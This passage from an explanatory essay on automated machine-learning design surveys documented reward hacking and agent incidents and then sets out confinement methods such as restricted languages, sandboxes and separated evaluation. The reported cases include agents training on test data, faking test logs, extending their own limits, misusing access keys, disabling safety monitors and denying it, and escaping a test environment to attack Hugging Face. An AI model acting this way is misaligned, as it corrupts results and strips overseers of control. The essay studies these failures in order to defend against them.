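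An evolved program with file access may be the hardest to judge. If Real and colleagues had given AutoML-Zero an operation that could write to any file on the computer, random edits would sometimes have produced programs that changed files. Selection would have kept any change that raised the score, including one that overwrote the correct answers. This could have happened without any part of the system recognizing the answer file, just as the best program switched weights during validation without any part recognizing validation.

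File access would also change the kind of optimization the search performs. In the original search, the evaluator cleared the memory before running each program, so no program could affect later ones. A file left on disk could change how later programs score. The search would then have some features of control, and its programs could shape their own conditions much as the recommenders shaped their audience. Clearing the disk between evaluations would prevent this.

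Grid search poses very little danger by itself, but the machine-learning engineer using it is a capable optimizer with an open-ended set of actions, who can plan for years, persuade colleagues and copy files to a private laptop. Development loops have therefore always contained an agent, and organizations use passwords, contracts and the threat of dismissal to limit what that agent can do. A design agent that takes over the engineer's work may receive the engineer's passwords, but a contract or the threat of dismissal will not restrain it in the same way.

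## What have these searchers done wrong so far?

In most recorded cases of misbehavior, automated designers produced false scores. Some have also wasted computing resources or tried to loosen their own limits. Agents have caused effects outside an experiment too, but nearly always while doing work other than model design. No recorded case of automated model design has led to serious harm.

These outcomes form a rough scale of severity:

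| Grade | What it covers |
|---|---|
| False score | A design's score overstates its quality |
| Wasted resources or altered limits | The searcher uses time, storage or money that nobody meant it to use, or tries to change a restriction on itself |
| Effects outside the experiment | The searcher changes, takes or uses something that belongs to people who have no part in the experiment |
| Serious harm | People or organizations suffer injury, large losses or lasting damage |

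The scale measures consequences regardless of intent, so a random edit and a deliberate deception can get the same grade. This makes it possible to compare an evolutionary algorithm with a language model. It also means a searcher's grade depends on what it had access to as well as how it behaved.

### Loopholes that blind search found

The oldest cases come from evolutionary search, which cannot plan. In *The Evolved Radio and Its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002), Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used evolutionary search to choose the connections between transistors on a circuit board. They wanted an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal by itself. Some circuits that scored well generated no signal. They were radio receivers that amplified signals from nearby computers, so they would have failed in another room.

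This is only a false score on the scale, but it shows that a search space can be larger than its list of options. The searcher could only open and close connections. Because the evaluator was a physical board in a working laboratory, some of those connections acted as an aerial, a possibility nobody had thought to exclude.

Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected similar stories from other researchers in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. In one, a system repaired faulty software through random edits and selection. Its evaluator compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted those files when it ran. With nothing left to compare against, the evaluator gave a perfect score to that candidate and to the rest of the population. Evolved programs can therefore tamper with the answers in practice, even when no part of the system has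 any information about what the files are for.

The same system "repaired" a sorting program by making it return an empty list, which the evaluator counted as sorted. In another story, programs competed at a version of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One won by placing its marks so far away that its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent the board and crashed.

AutoML-Zero's program with the teacher's weights written into it is the same kind of exploit. Lehman and colleagues gathered stories that researchers thought worth telling, so their collection doesn't show how common such exploits are. Tuners that choose from a short list of numerical settings have failed in much more ordinary ways, mostly through lucky scores and crashed trials.

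### The first language-model searchers

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the first systems in which language models carried out whole machine-learning projects. Built by the Tokyo company Sakana AI with academic partners, the system proposed an idea, edited the code for a small experiment, ran it and wrote a paper about the results. When experiments ran past their time limit, the system sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. In one run, it wrote code that relaunched itself, and the processes multiplied until a person stepped in. In another, it saved the model after every training step and filled nearly a terabyte of storage.

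These are cases of wasted resources or altered limits, and they happened during actual model design. Lu and colleagues ran the system with very little sandboxing. The terabyte of saved models looks like carelessness that any new student might show. Editing the time limit is more worrying, because the system treated a restriction on its work like anything else it could change.

In February 2025, Sakana announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write faster GPU code for common machine-learning operations. The company publicly reported speedups of 10 to 100 times. Outside users then tested the code, and one measured a threefold slowdown. Sakana acknowledged that the system had found a memory-handling flaw in the evaluator that let some programs avoid the correctness check.

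The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) searches over versions of a coding agent's own code. The agent sometimes produced logs of software tests it had never run, then relied on them as evidence that its changes worked. When the researchers asked the system to reduce such fabrications, one version got a perfect score by defeating the check that counted them, despite explicit instructions not to.

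In June 2025, METR published some of the first measurements of how often models reward-hack. OpenAI's o3 did so in about 30 percent of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 0.7 percent of runs on a broader set of software tasks. One likely reason for the difference is that o3 could read the scoring code on the research tasks.

In the task with the highest rate of cheating, the agent had to make a fine-tuning script run faster. According to instructions quoted by BlueDot Impact, a solution counted only if its weights stayed within a fixed distance of a set of reference weights. An agent can meet that condition by copying the right weights instead of training, and o3 cheated in nearly every run. METR considered this sort of cheating fairly harmless at the time because it was easy to spot and the models described it openly.

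### Training on the test

A more recent experiment comes closest to making a narrow model. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a small language model and asked them to make it as good as possible at one benchmark, such as a test of school mathematics or of writing Python functions. Each agent had ten hours on one GPU, a command line and internet access. The rules forbade training on the benchmark's test data, changing the evaluation code and submitting a different model. A language model then audited each run, and flagged runs received the score of the untrained model.

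In the main audit, the judge raised 23 flags against five agents. Agents obtained false scores in several ways. MiniMax M2.5 trained its model on all 448 questions of a science benchmark, repeated ten times. Claude Opus 4.6 put test problems into its training data, presented as synthetic examples, and in one case tried to disguise them. Kimi K2.5 submitted the developer's finished model after its own attempts produced garbage, and admitted this in a code comment.

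A case involving GPT-5.1 Codex Max was slightly more serious. The agent had a key to OpenAI's paid service that it was allowed to use only for evaluation. Two and a half hours into the run, it noted that using the key to generate training data was against the rules. About four and a half hours later, after several failed attempts at training, it did so anyway, spending money on a forbidden purpose. Rank and colleagues suspect that the agent could no longer see the text containing the rule, in which case it had forgotten the rule rather than defied it.

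Some of the contamination looks accidental. One benchmark's public files include a part labelled "train" that holds the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max repeatedly failed to detect this.

Opus 4.6 had the highest average score, 23.2 percent, and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Rank and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. But the second-place agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 21.6 percent with no flags, so how a developer trains its model may matter as much as how capable the model is. In a later version of *PostTrainBench*, the best agent reached 27.9 percent, and the same kinds of cheating still occurred. The developers' own finished models averaged 51.1 percent.

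### How often do agents cheat?

Rates from different studies are hard to compare, because cheating depends heavily on whether a task offers an easy opportunity. Prasad and colleagues put an opportunity into each of their three tasks on purpose. In one of them, the agent has to predict a number *y* for each row of a table, and many rows come from the same source, such as one user or one device:

$$y = \beta^{\top}x + b_e + \text{noise}$$

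Here *x* is a list of 50 features, β is a set of weights that an agent can learn, and *b*ₑ is an offset specific to source *e*. The features contain no information about the offset. But the same sources appear in the training data and the public test data, so an agent can estimate the offset by averaging the source's known values. A hidden test set contains only new sources, so this method doesn't work there.

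In the second task, the training data contains near-copies of the test rows. In the third, coin flips decide the labels, so an honest agent can only report that there is nothing to learn.

Prasad and colleagues tested seven agents and had two language models judge every run. On average, the judges found reward hacking in 57.1 percent of runs. The rate was 82.5 percent for the task with shared sources, 72.5 percent for the one with near-copies and 16.3 percent for the one with coin flips. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of any agent, 76.1 percent, and Kimi K2.5 had the lowest, 20.8 percent. Kimi's low rate is partly misleading because more than half of its runs recorded no experiments.

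Half of the runs included a written rule against such shortcuts, but the rule lowered the average rate of shortcuts only from 60.2 to 54.0 percent. GPT-5.4's rate fell the most, from 62 to 38 percent, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 51 to 59 percent.

The figure for agents without the rule may exaggerate the problem. Averaging by source is a normal technique when the same customers will return, and these agents had been asked only for the best public score. The 54 percent figure is more troubling because it comes from agents that had been specifically warned about shared sources and other leaks.

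Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) report a more reassuring result in *Aligning Autoresearch*. They wanted to collect examples of cheating from research agents running on GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, but the agents rarely cheated when the instructions explicitly prohibited it. They therefore created most of their dataset, 128 of 169 runs, by inserting artificial hacks into honest runs. Their agents worked on ordinary research tasks without planted shortcuts, which probably explains much of the difference from Prasad and colleagues' results. The models were also different, and GPT-5.4, an earlier model in the same family as GPT-5.5, had been the most responsive to a rule.

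Cheating is also more common when the agent controls more of the research. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, tested 17 language models on 38 tasks without telling them to cheat. They cheated at a rate of 30.5 percent on tasks that covered an open-ended research pipeline and 2.9 percent on narrower ones. METR's two rates from 2025 differ in the same direction.

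#### When is a bad result a hack?

Some of the hacks that Li and colleagues list are unmistakable. One agent, assigned to speed up a system that serves a language model, raised the measured speed from 844 to 1,238 tokens per second by returning dummy tokens during the test. Others are harder to classify. Li and colleagues mention that METR watched agents try to train a small language model to a target loss as fast as possible. Some agents stopped training the moment they reached the target, and METR needed the contest's human maintainer to separate fragile gains from legitimate ones.

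Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, avoid such judgments by using two sets of tests. Their 30 tasks involve writing large programs, from a file parser to an operating system, so they concern coding agents in general and not model design. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests combine features. A database might pass its tests for joining tables and for grouping rows but fail when a query does both. If *s*_val and *s*_test are the shares of visible and hidden tests that a program passes, the reward-hacking gap is:

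$$\Delta = s_{\text{val}} - s_{\text{test}}$$

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whatever their ability. The gap at the 90th percentile, a measure of the worst cases, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that just looked up memorized test inputs.

That compiler was clearly a cheat, but many of the other gaps may come from ordinary bugs. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits incompetence at least as well as dishonesty. A developer deciding whether to trust a score can ignore the difference, but it matters when judging whether the agent is dangerous, because failing to make two features work together doesn't show any tendency to break rules.

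Zhao and colleagues also ran the agents with three search procedures. With OpenAI's Codex, Karpathy's rule of always keeping the best version so far produced the largest gap, but with the open-source agent OpenCode, a branching search produced a larger gap than Karpathy's rule did. With Claude Code, all three procedures gave gaps of 43 to 48 points. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap for any agent.

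All these rates also depend on how accurate the judges are. Li and colleagues asked eight language models to find the hacked commands in runs that contained a median of 264 commands and usually just one hack. Claude Opus 5 did best. On average, it found 73 percent of the hacked commands in a run, and 70 percent of the commands it flagged were real hacks. A language model that audits long runs will probably miss some cheating and report some that did not happen.

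### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Most design loops keep a record of what has worked, and later proposals build on it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested what happens when such a record contains a cheat. Each programming problem in the experiments had a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to satisfy the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

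OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna model cheated in 7 percent of cases when working alone. In teams that shared a record of submissions, 94 percent of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats helped less than one might expect. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and they were labelled as rejected in the record, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Acceptance also suggests that the method is allowed, and agents often cited it as a reason for copying.

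Even with an empty record, and so no example to copy, 30 of 68 agents cheated when told that code passing the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 when not told this. Such acceptance rules are standard in automated design. Karpathy's agent keeps any change that improves the score, and AlphaEvolve puts earlier high-scoring programs into the prompt for the next one. If one of those programs exploits a flaw in the evaluator, the model writing the next program may well imitate it. This is an inference, because Vaid did not test a search for model designs.

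Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of those that started with an empty record. The figure fell to 39 percent when a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see an accepted cheat.

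Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating was 12 percent at the end. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule.

The experimental design made cheating unusually tempting because no program could pass every test without it. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. A development loop with a sound evaluator would give agents fewer reasons to cheat and fewer cheats to copy.

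### A self-improving loop that cheated less

Selection does not always favour cheating. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, used one research agent to rewrite the code that controls how another agent searches, what it remembers and how it checks its results. The language model inside the rewritten agent stayed the same. Each new version worked through a fixed set of tasks using public scores and was then graded on private data. The loop kept a rewrite only if the private grade improved. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and kept seven.

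Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on writing GPU code, a kind of task the search had not used. The starting agent reward-hacked in 55 percent of 38 test cases, a version from the middle of the run in 39 percent, and the final version in 32 percent. An agent that people at the researchers' company, Weco AI, had developed over two years also did so in 39 percent.

Code counted as a hack if it ran more than 2 percent faster by itself but then either lost over half of that speedup or crashed in real training. As with SpecBench, this definition includes fragile code as well as cheating. The fall from 55 to 32 percent is a difference of nine test cases, so part of it could be chance. Still, a loop that selected for cheating should have raised the rate.

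The private grades are a plausible explanation for the lower rate. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that the loop rejected had beaten the current agent on the public scores, so a loop without private data could have kept them. One accepted rewrite also added a standing reminder that the result would depend on hidden data. Srikanth and colleagues could not establish which changes had lowered the rate.

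The final agent also included a patch for one task's scoring script, which failed completely if any single test case failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the loop repaired the broken evaluation instead of exploiting it. The repair was sensible, and would have helped the agent's grade too. But a searcher changed how its own evaluation worked, which is uncomfortable even though the researchers happened to approve of this change.

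### Effects outside the experiment

In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing incidents of misbehavior by its own models. *Self-generated prompts & deception* (Financial Express, 2026) described the first six. By mid-October the list had 19 entries, according to *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (Financiarul), a Romanian report on the four newest. The table shows some of these incidents and the July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

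| What happened | What the agent was supposed to do | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A model hid mistakes or misbehavior from the user by adding instructions to its own summaries | Complete tasks during its own training | False score, or close to it |
| A model that checked other models' work tried to upload fraudulent evaluation reports | Evaluate results | False score, attempted |
| An agent used an exposed access key without permission, then invented the figures it could not find | Answer a question about earnings in a California county | Effects outside the experiment |
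| An agent paid for something from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | Complete a test task | Effects outside the experiment |
| An agent entered an organization's internal system, changed it and downloaded 147,451 rows of data | Search for public information | Effects outside the experiment |
| An agent got past a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data | Complete a task that another AI model would check | Effects outside the experiment |
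| Agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face | Solve cybersecurity tests | Effects outside the experiment, and the closest to serious harm |

None of these accounts describes an agent that was designing a model. In the first case, the misbehaving model was the one being trained. The model with the fraudulent reports comes closest to the subject because it had the evaluator's role, and a language model that does the scoring can misbehave too.

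The Hugging Face attack is the most serious case and also the least typical. OpenAI says it was measuring the hacking ability of an unreleased research model and had switched off certain safeguards to see its full ability. Investigators from METR (2026), who worked at OpenAI for six days, describe a multi-day hack that agents coordinated through an unsanctioned message board. An agent looking for a better image classifier is not asked to hack anything. But a developer may rent a proposer with similar abilities, and it would still have them while working on the classifier.

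*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, gives a comparable account. Claude acted on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, in ways that nobody intended. It usually got past a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal. These actions, too, show what similar agents do, but they are not known to have come from model design.

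NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* reported that OpenAI disclosed on October 20 that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring during two coding jobs, and that one of them had then denied it. As far as the accounts show, neither job involved designing a model, but both were the kind of software work that design agents do routinely. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), but also said it had no satisfying explanation.

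Persistence does connect several of these incidents with the cases from model design. The AI Scientist tried to extend its time limit. Kimi K2.5 failed to train a model and submitted someone else's. The agent seeking hospital data was blocked and kept trying until it found a way around. In Flint's terms, each behaved like the robot that lifts its ball over a barrier. Whether that behavior was judged good or bad depended largely on what the system reached by getting past the obstacle.

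False scores may also contribute to more serious misbehavior later. Financiarul quotes an essay by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who suspects that OpenAI's training had rewarded successful cheating before the Hugging Face attack. If a scoring program misses a cheat, the model is rewarded and becomes more likely to cheat again. In the hospital-data case, the AI model that checked the answers did not consistently flag the unauthorized access. Bengio's explanation is a hypothesis, but it gives developers a reason to take false scores seriously even when they can easily discard the affected design.

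MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that exploits now tend to involve more steps, and more complex ones, and that models often reason explicitly about fooling the grader. MIRI, which Karnofsky criticized in 2012 under its earlier name, has long argued that advanced AI is dangerous, but the report's description fits the change from o3's copied weights to the incidents of 2026.

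### What does the absence of serious harm show?

A long record without serious harm is evidence of safety only if a hazardous searcher would have produced a different record. Let *H* stand for the possibility that a searcher is hazardous and *S* for the possibility that it is safe. Bayes' rule gives the odds after a number of runs without harm:

$$\frac{P(H \mid \text{no harm})}{P(S \mid \text{no harm})} = \frac{P(H)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(\text{no harm} \mid H)}{P(\text{no harm} \mid S)}$$

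If a hazardous searcher with broad access would cause serious harm in one run out of a hundred, and a safe one never would, the chance that the hazardous one completes 300 runs without serious harm is 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5 percent. Three hundred harmless runs would therefore cut the odds that the searcher is hazardous by a factor of twenty. But when the searcher can only return 14 numbers to a fixed training script, even a hazardous one would almost certainly cause no serious harm, so a million harmless runs would barely change the odds.

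Bayesian optimizers and evolutionary searches have run for decades without a disaster, but nearly all of them could only adjust settings, networks or small programs. Their history is good evidence that such limited searches are safe to run, but not evidence about whether an agent with passwords and an internet connection is safe.

PostTrainBench is more informative, since its agents had a command line and internet access. Even if none of the 84 runs by Opus 4.6 had caused serious harm, a true rate of 3.5 percent would still produce that result one time in twenty. The judge was looking for contaminated data and forbidden models, so it could have missed an effect on someone else's computer.

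Even a company that is looking for incidents can take months to find them. Financiarul reports that OpenAI found three of the four newest incidents on its list only in August or September, although all four had happened in June. CTech quotes OpenAI as saying that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misbehavior during training, evaluation and deployment. Nobody has published the total number of agent runs behind these incidents, so readers cannot calculate an incident rate from the list.

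Earlier reassurance also became outdated quickly. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue begun in spring 2026, lists 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something. METR noted that no agent in the catalogue had taken effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. METR made that assessment before OpenAI's October disclosures.

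## Can the search be confined and still be useful?

Monitoring detects misbehavior after it has begun, but a developer can also limit a searcher in advance in three ways. Restricting the search space makes some actions impossible to express. Running proposed code in a sandbox limits what that code can access. Separating the evaluation keeps the scoring program and the final data out of the searcher's reach. All three have drawbacks, but these are often small for narrow models, and in some experiments a restricted searcher found better designs than a freer one.

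### Actions a searcher cannot express

A searcher limited to Centaur's 14 numbers, Dong and Yang's cells or AutoML-Zero's list of operations has no way to open a file. But it also can't find a design that needs a part nobody listed.

A small programming language gives the search more room. Starlark resembles Python but is meant for configuration files. Its programs are short-lived, mainly produce structured data, and have no side effects outside the application that runs them. According to the documentation of starlark-pyo3, a package for running Starlark from Python, the language's design principles rule out access to the file system, the network and the clock. A design agent could write a Starlark program that returns the layout of a neural network, and a trusted program would then build and train it. This protection depends on the application, because a developer can give Starlark programs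 a function that saves files.

Such languages also exclude most machine-learning code. *Sandbox Isolation*, the documentation of the restricted Python interpreter Monty, lists outside packages, most of the standard library, files, network connections and launching other programs among the things Monty blocks. A program running in Monty can describe a neural network but cannot use the packages normally used to train one.

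### Editing a tree instead of writing code

*LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes LLMasTool, a searcher in which the language model never writes the code of a network part. An ordinary program extracts 1,422 modules from the source code of four public libraries. These modules are reusable parts such as convolution blocks and attention layers. The program stores each network as a tree, with modules as branches and settings such as width as leaves. A search step can change settings, swap a module, insert or delete one, combine several into a new one, or repeat a kind of change that worked before.

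The program does much of its planning with random draws and arithmetic. For each operation, it draws a number from a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *f*) distribution, where *s* is how many times the operation has improved accuracy and *f* is how many times it has failed. It then uses the operation with the highest draw. An operation with six successes in ten tries has an average draw of 7/12, or 0.58. An untried operation averages 0.5, but its draws vary more, so the program still sometimes picks it. Half the time, the program ignores these records and picks an operation at random.

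The program may also choose at random which module to replace and what to put there. The language model then works out the remaining details, such as the settings that make the new module fit its neighbours. Before training, the program checks that the network runs, stays within the size limits and contains the intended change.

Yoshimura and colleagues followed the training procedure and size limits of Dong and Yang's benchmark, so their results are directly comparable with those of its 15,625 cells. The table also includes NADER, an earlier system in which language models generate network graphs using ideas from research papers. The figures are test accuracies in percent on three image datasets.

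| | Networks tried | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet16-120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the 15,625 cells | All | 94.37 | 73.51 | 47.31 |
| NADER | 500 | 94.62 | 76.00 | 50.52 |
| LLMasTool | 100 | 95.08 | 76.52 | 50.43 |
| LLMasTool | 500 | 95.31 | 77.83 | 53.20 |

After 100 networks, LLMasTool had already beaten the best cell in the old search space on all three datasets. No search confined to that space could have matched this result, so a developer can gain a lot by widening a space without opening it to arbitrary code.

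Giving the language model more freedom made the results worse. In a quick test on another image dataset, with 100 networks and one pass through the training data, the starting network was 24.2 percent accurate. Having the language model rewrite the network's code raised accuracy to 28.6 percent. Having it plan changes to the tree raised accuracy to 33.4 percent, and the full system reached 40.8 percent. With 100 passes through the data, code writing reached 75.0 percent and the full system 81.7 percent. In a test that allowed only module swaps, accuracy was 35.6 percent when both the location and the new module were chosen at random, and 30.0 percent when the language model chose them.

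This is weak evidence against code-writing agents in general. The language model had only 8 billion parameters, and in the code-writing test the researchers told it only to improve the architecture. Ferreira and colleagues found that small models edit code poorly and that larger ones do much better. The quick tests also seem noisy. When the researchers lowered the share of random choices from 50 to 20 percent, accuracy fell from 40.8 to 34.7 percent.

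LLMasTool cannot use anything outside its libraries. It can't yet handle some newer vision models that use custom GPU code, according to Yoshimura and colleagues. Its safety depends on what the modules do. The extraction program accepts any PyTorch source code, so a developer should give it only code that people have reviewed. The prompt forbids the language model from using pretrained weights, which suggests that the tree can express more than its designers wanted.

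### Named slots

*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* describes AgentNAS, a system that gives the language model a lot of freedom at first and then removes it from the search. The model studies the data and proposes up to eight networks at a time, each with a training recipe. After at most 160 trials, the best network becomes the starting design. The model then turns this design into a scaffold with up to 20 named slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each. One slot might hold a whole stage of the network, and another either an extra normalization layer or nothing. Finally, an ordinary evolutionary search looks for the best combination of alternatives.

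Twenty slots with eight alternatives each allow 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, combinations. But they contain at most 160 modules, few enough for a person to read them all before the final search begins.

AgentNAS beat the best published result on 11 of 17 tasks, including classifying heart rhythms and finding cosmic rays in telescope images. The starting designs alone did so on 10 tasks. When the researchers repeated six tasks ten times each, the final search clearly improved the results on three, but average test error rose on the other three. A full run cost about $58 on average, including $13 for the language model.

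Random search did about as well as evolution within the slots, and each won on three tasks. On one task, counting the kinds of object in a grid of four pictures, a random search of 160 combinations reached an error of 11.3 percent, compared with 69.1 percent for 1,000 random designs from an older, more general space. Much of a good search's success again comes from the options in the space, which a language model supplied in this case.

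The method therefore fails when the language model fills the slots badly. Faulty alternatives written by the small model Qwen3.6 raised the error on a language-identification task from 2.4 to 52.9 percent. On a fluid-flow task, every alternative that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for the main layers kept the same basic operation, so the search had no meaningfully different options.

Tighter limits sometimes improved results. With a much lower cap on network size, AgentNAS did worse on CIFAR-100 but better on the other two tasks in the test. On one of them, classifying land cover from satellite images, the error fell from 10.9 to 9.4 percent while the network shrank from 54.7 million parameters to 3.3 million.

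Drexler also recommended restricting the information that a system receives. In some runs, the AgentNAS researchers hid the subject of the task and told the language model only the data's shape and a few technical details. Telling the model the subject cut the error on a digit-multiplication task from 3.5 to 1.0 percent, but raised it from 31.4 to 35.3 percent on predicting chess results. Judging from the logs, the model seems to have explored the data less when it treated the answer as already known. These are single runs, so the exact differences mean little.

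The slots confine only the final search. Before that, the language model runs its own Python code to explore the data, and it also writes the code that fills every slot. An approved list limits the training recipe to three optimizers and a few other choices, but the prompt includes an instruction to write any unlisted data augmentation into the network itself. Limiting one part of a design achieves little if another part can contain arbitrary code. AgentNAS therefore needs a sandbox more than LLMasTool does.

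### Running code in a sandbox

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends giving each component of an agent a restricted view of the files, limited network access, and no passwords or keys unless someone explicitly grants them.

OpenAI faced this problem early, when it tested programs written by a language model, as described in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). The usual tool is a container, which gives a program its own set of files but can share resources with the host machine. OpenAI's engineers added gVisor, software that emulates those resources so the program does not use the host's directly. They also used a firewall to block every connection except those needed to control the experiment.

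*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes how a recent research system confines its experiments. Each experiment runs in a container that the system deletes afterwards. The code runs without administrator rights, with 8 GB of memory and a default time limit of five to ten minutes. Common datasets are read-only. The system also rejects code that contains certain commands or imports unapproved modules. By default, the network is on while the system installs software and fetches data, and it goes off before the experiment starts. A cautious developer would therefore prepare the software and data in advance.

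A virtual machine isolates the code from the host more strongly because it runs its own operating system. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a small one can start in under 200 milliseconds, which hardly matters for a five-minute training run. But AutoML-Zero runs 10,000 programs per second, and starting a new virtual machine for each one, at 200 milliseconds apiece, would turn one second of search into about half an hour. For very fast searches, restricting the list of allowed operations provides protection with less delay.

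Wang and Zheng (2026) point out in *Sandlock* that containers and virtual machines also require extra privileges and system images that must be maintained. Their tool uses the Linux kernel to enforce rules on a single process without administrator rights, and it can undo changes to files. However, the process still shares the host's kernel, so a virtual machine is the more cautious choice for code from a capable agent.

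Resource limits affect which designs win. Of roughly 4,500 networks in the AgentNAS experiments, only 1.5 percent ran out of memory, but 38 percent of the successful trial runs used at least 95 percent of their one-hour limit. A slow network that would have been best with more time can lose under this limit. Losing internet access probably hinders a research agent more, because it can no longer look up papers or install a missing package. *AutoResearchClaw* reduces this problem by preinstalling more than 80 scientific packages.

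A sandbox gives full protection only if every relevant effect has to pass through it, and capable agents have gotten around restrictions before. The sandbox also confines the code but not the language model, which often runs on another company's servers. The developer still has to decide what text may pass between the code and the model.

### Keeping the score out of reach

Even a searcher that never cheats needs separated evaluation. Suppose *n* designs are equally good, and each score equals the true value plus Gaussian noise *X* with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. The searcher picks the highest score, which is too high by the largest of the *n* noise terms. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) includes a short proof of how large this error can be on average. For any positive number *t*:

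$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[\max X_i]} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{t \max X_i}\bigr] \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{tX_i}\bigr] \;\le\; n\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$$

The first step holds because the exponential curve bends upward, and the second because the largest of several positive numbers cannot exceed their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by *t* gives an upper limit of ln *n*/*t* + *t*σ²/2. This is smallest when *t* is √(2 ln *n*)/σ, so:

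$$\mathbb{E}[\max X_i] \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$$

For 300 trials, the best design therefore looks better than it is by at most 3.4σ on average, and by about 2.9σ if the errors are independent. The bound grows slowly, reaching only 4.5σ for 30,000 trials. But *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) proves that even the better of two independent noisy scores is too high on average.

Using 300 for *n* assumes that the searcher chose all its designs before seeing any scores. An adaptive searcher can gradually fit the quirks of the validation data, so the safe value of *n* is the number of designs it could have ended up with. If *b* bits are enough to describe any of them, *n* is at most 2ᵇ. At 30 bits, the bound is already 6.4σ. A short description leaves little room for memorized answers. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* uses a related idea to examine whether a failure to compress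 an agent's strategy can reveal that the strategy exploits the validation set.

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) kept evaluation separate from their agent for Kaggle competitions. The agent trains its models on 80 percent of the labelled data. A separate container scores each solution on another 10 percent, and the agent sees the score but not the labels. The last 10 percent is not used in the search, only to choose the final solution. In *FML-bench* (2026), a set of 18 research tasks, the benchmark's framework, not the agent, similarly separates validation from test data, so an agent cannot get the split wrong.

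Hambardzumyan and colleagues gave up a fifth of their training data under this arrangement, but their agent still beat rivals that could use all of it. Earlier work had found that if agents had picked their final submissions by test score instead of validation score, the share of runs that won a medal would have been 9 to 13 percentage points higher. Hambardzumyan and colleagues concluded that noisy evaluation, rather than memorized data, had caused most of the apparent overfitting in earlier agents. Consistent scoring may therefore help an honest agent search as much as it limits cheating.

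A further safeguard is to accept only source code and retrain the model from it on a clean machine, as Chi and colleagues did in AI4AI-Bench. This keeps weights that an agent trained on forbidden data out of the product, but requires at least one more training run per finalist. The code can still contain answers written in as constants, so the final data must also stay hidden.

### A design agent for hospital triage

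Suppose a hospital wants a classifier that marks arriving patients as urgent or not urgent, based on their age, vital signs and a nurse's short note. It has records of 50,000 visits, 5 percent of them urgent, and wants a design agent to find a good model. It could confine the agent like this:

| Layer | Choice | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Search space | Slots for approved model types, and short Starlark programs that compute features from information recorded on arrival | No new kinds of layer and no outside data |
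| Sandbox | A new virtual machine for each run, with no network, read-only records without names, 30 minutes, 16 GB of memory and 20 GB of storage | Slow designs lose, and the agent cannot install packages |
| Text sent to the language model | Scores and types of error, but no raw logs | Faults are harder to diagnose |
| Evaluation | A separate machine with 5,000 visits for the search, 5,000 for the final choice, and the next three months' visits for one last test | A fifth of the records and a three-month wait |
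| Retraining | Staff train the chosen design again on a clean machine | One more training run |

Restricting the features to information recorded on arrival prevents the easy mistake of including a field such as "moved to intensive care", which would predict urgency very well but is unknown when the patient walks in. Keeping raw logs from the language model matters because an error message can contain part of a patient's record.

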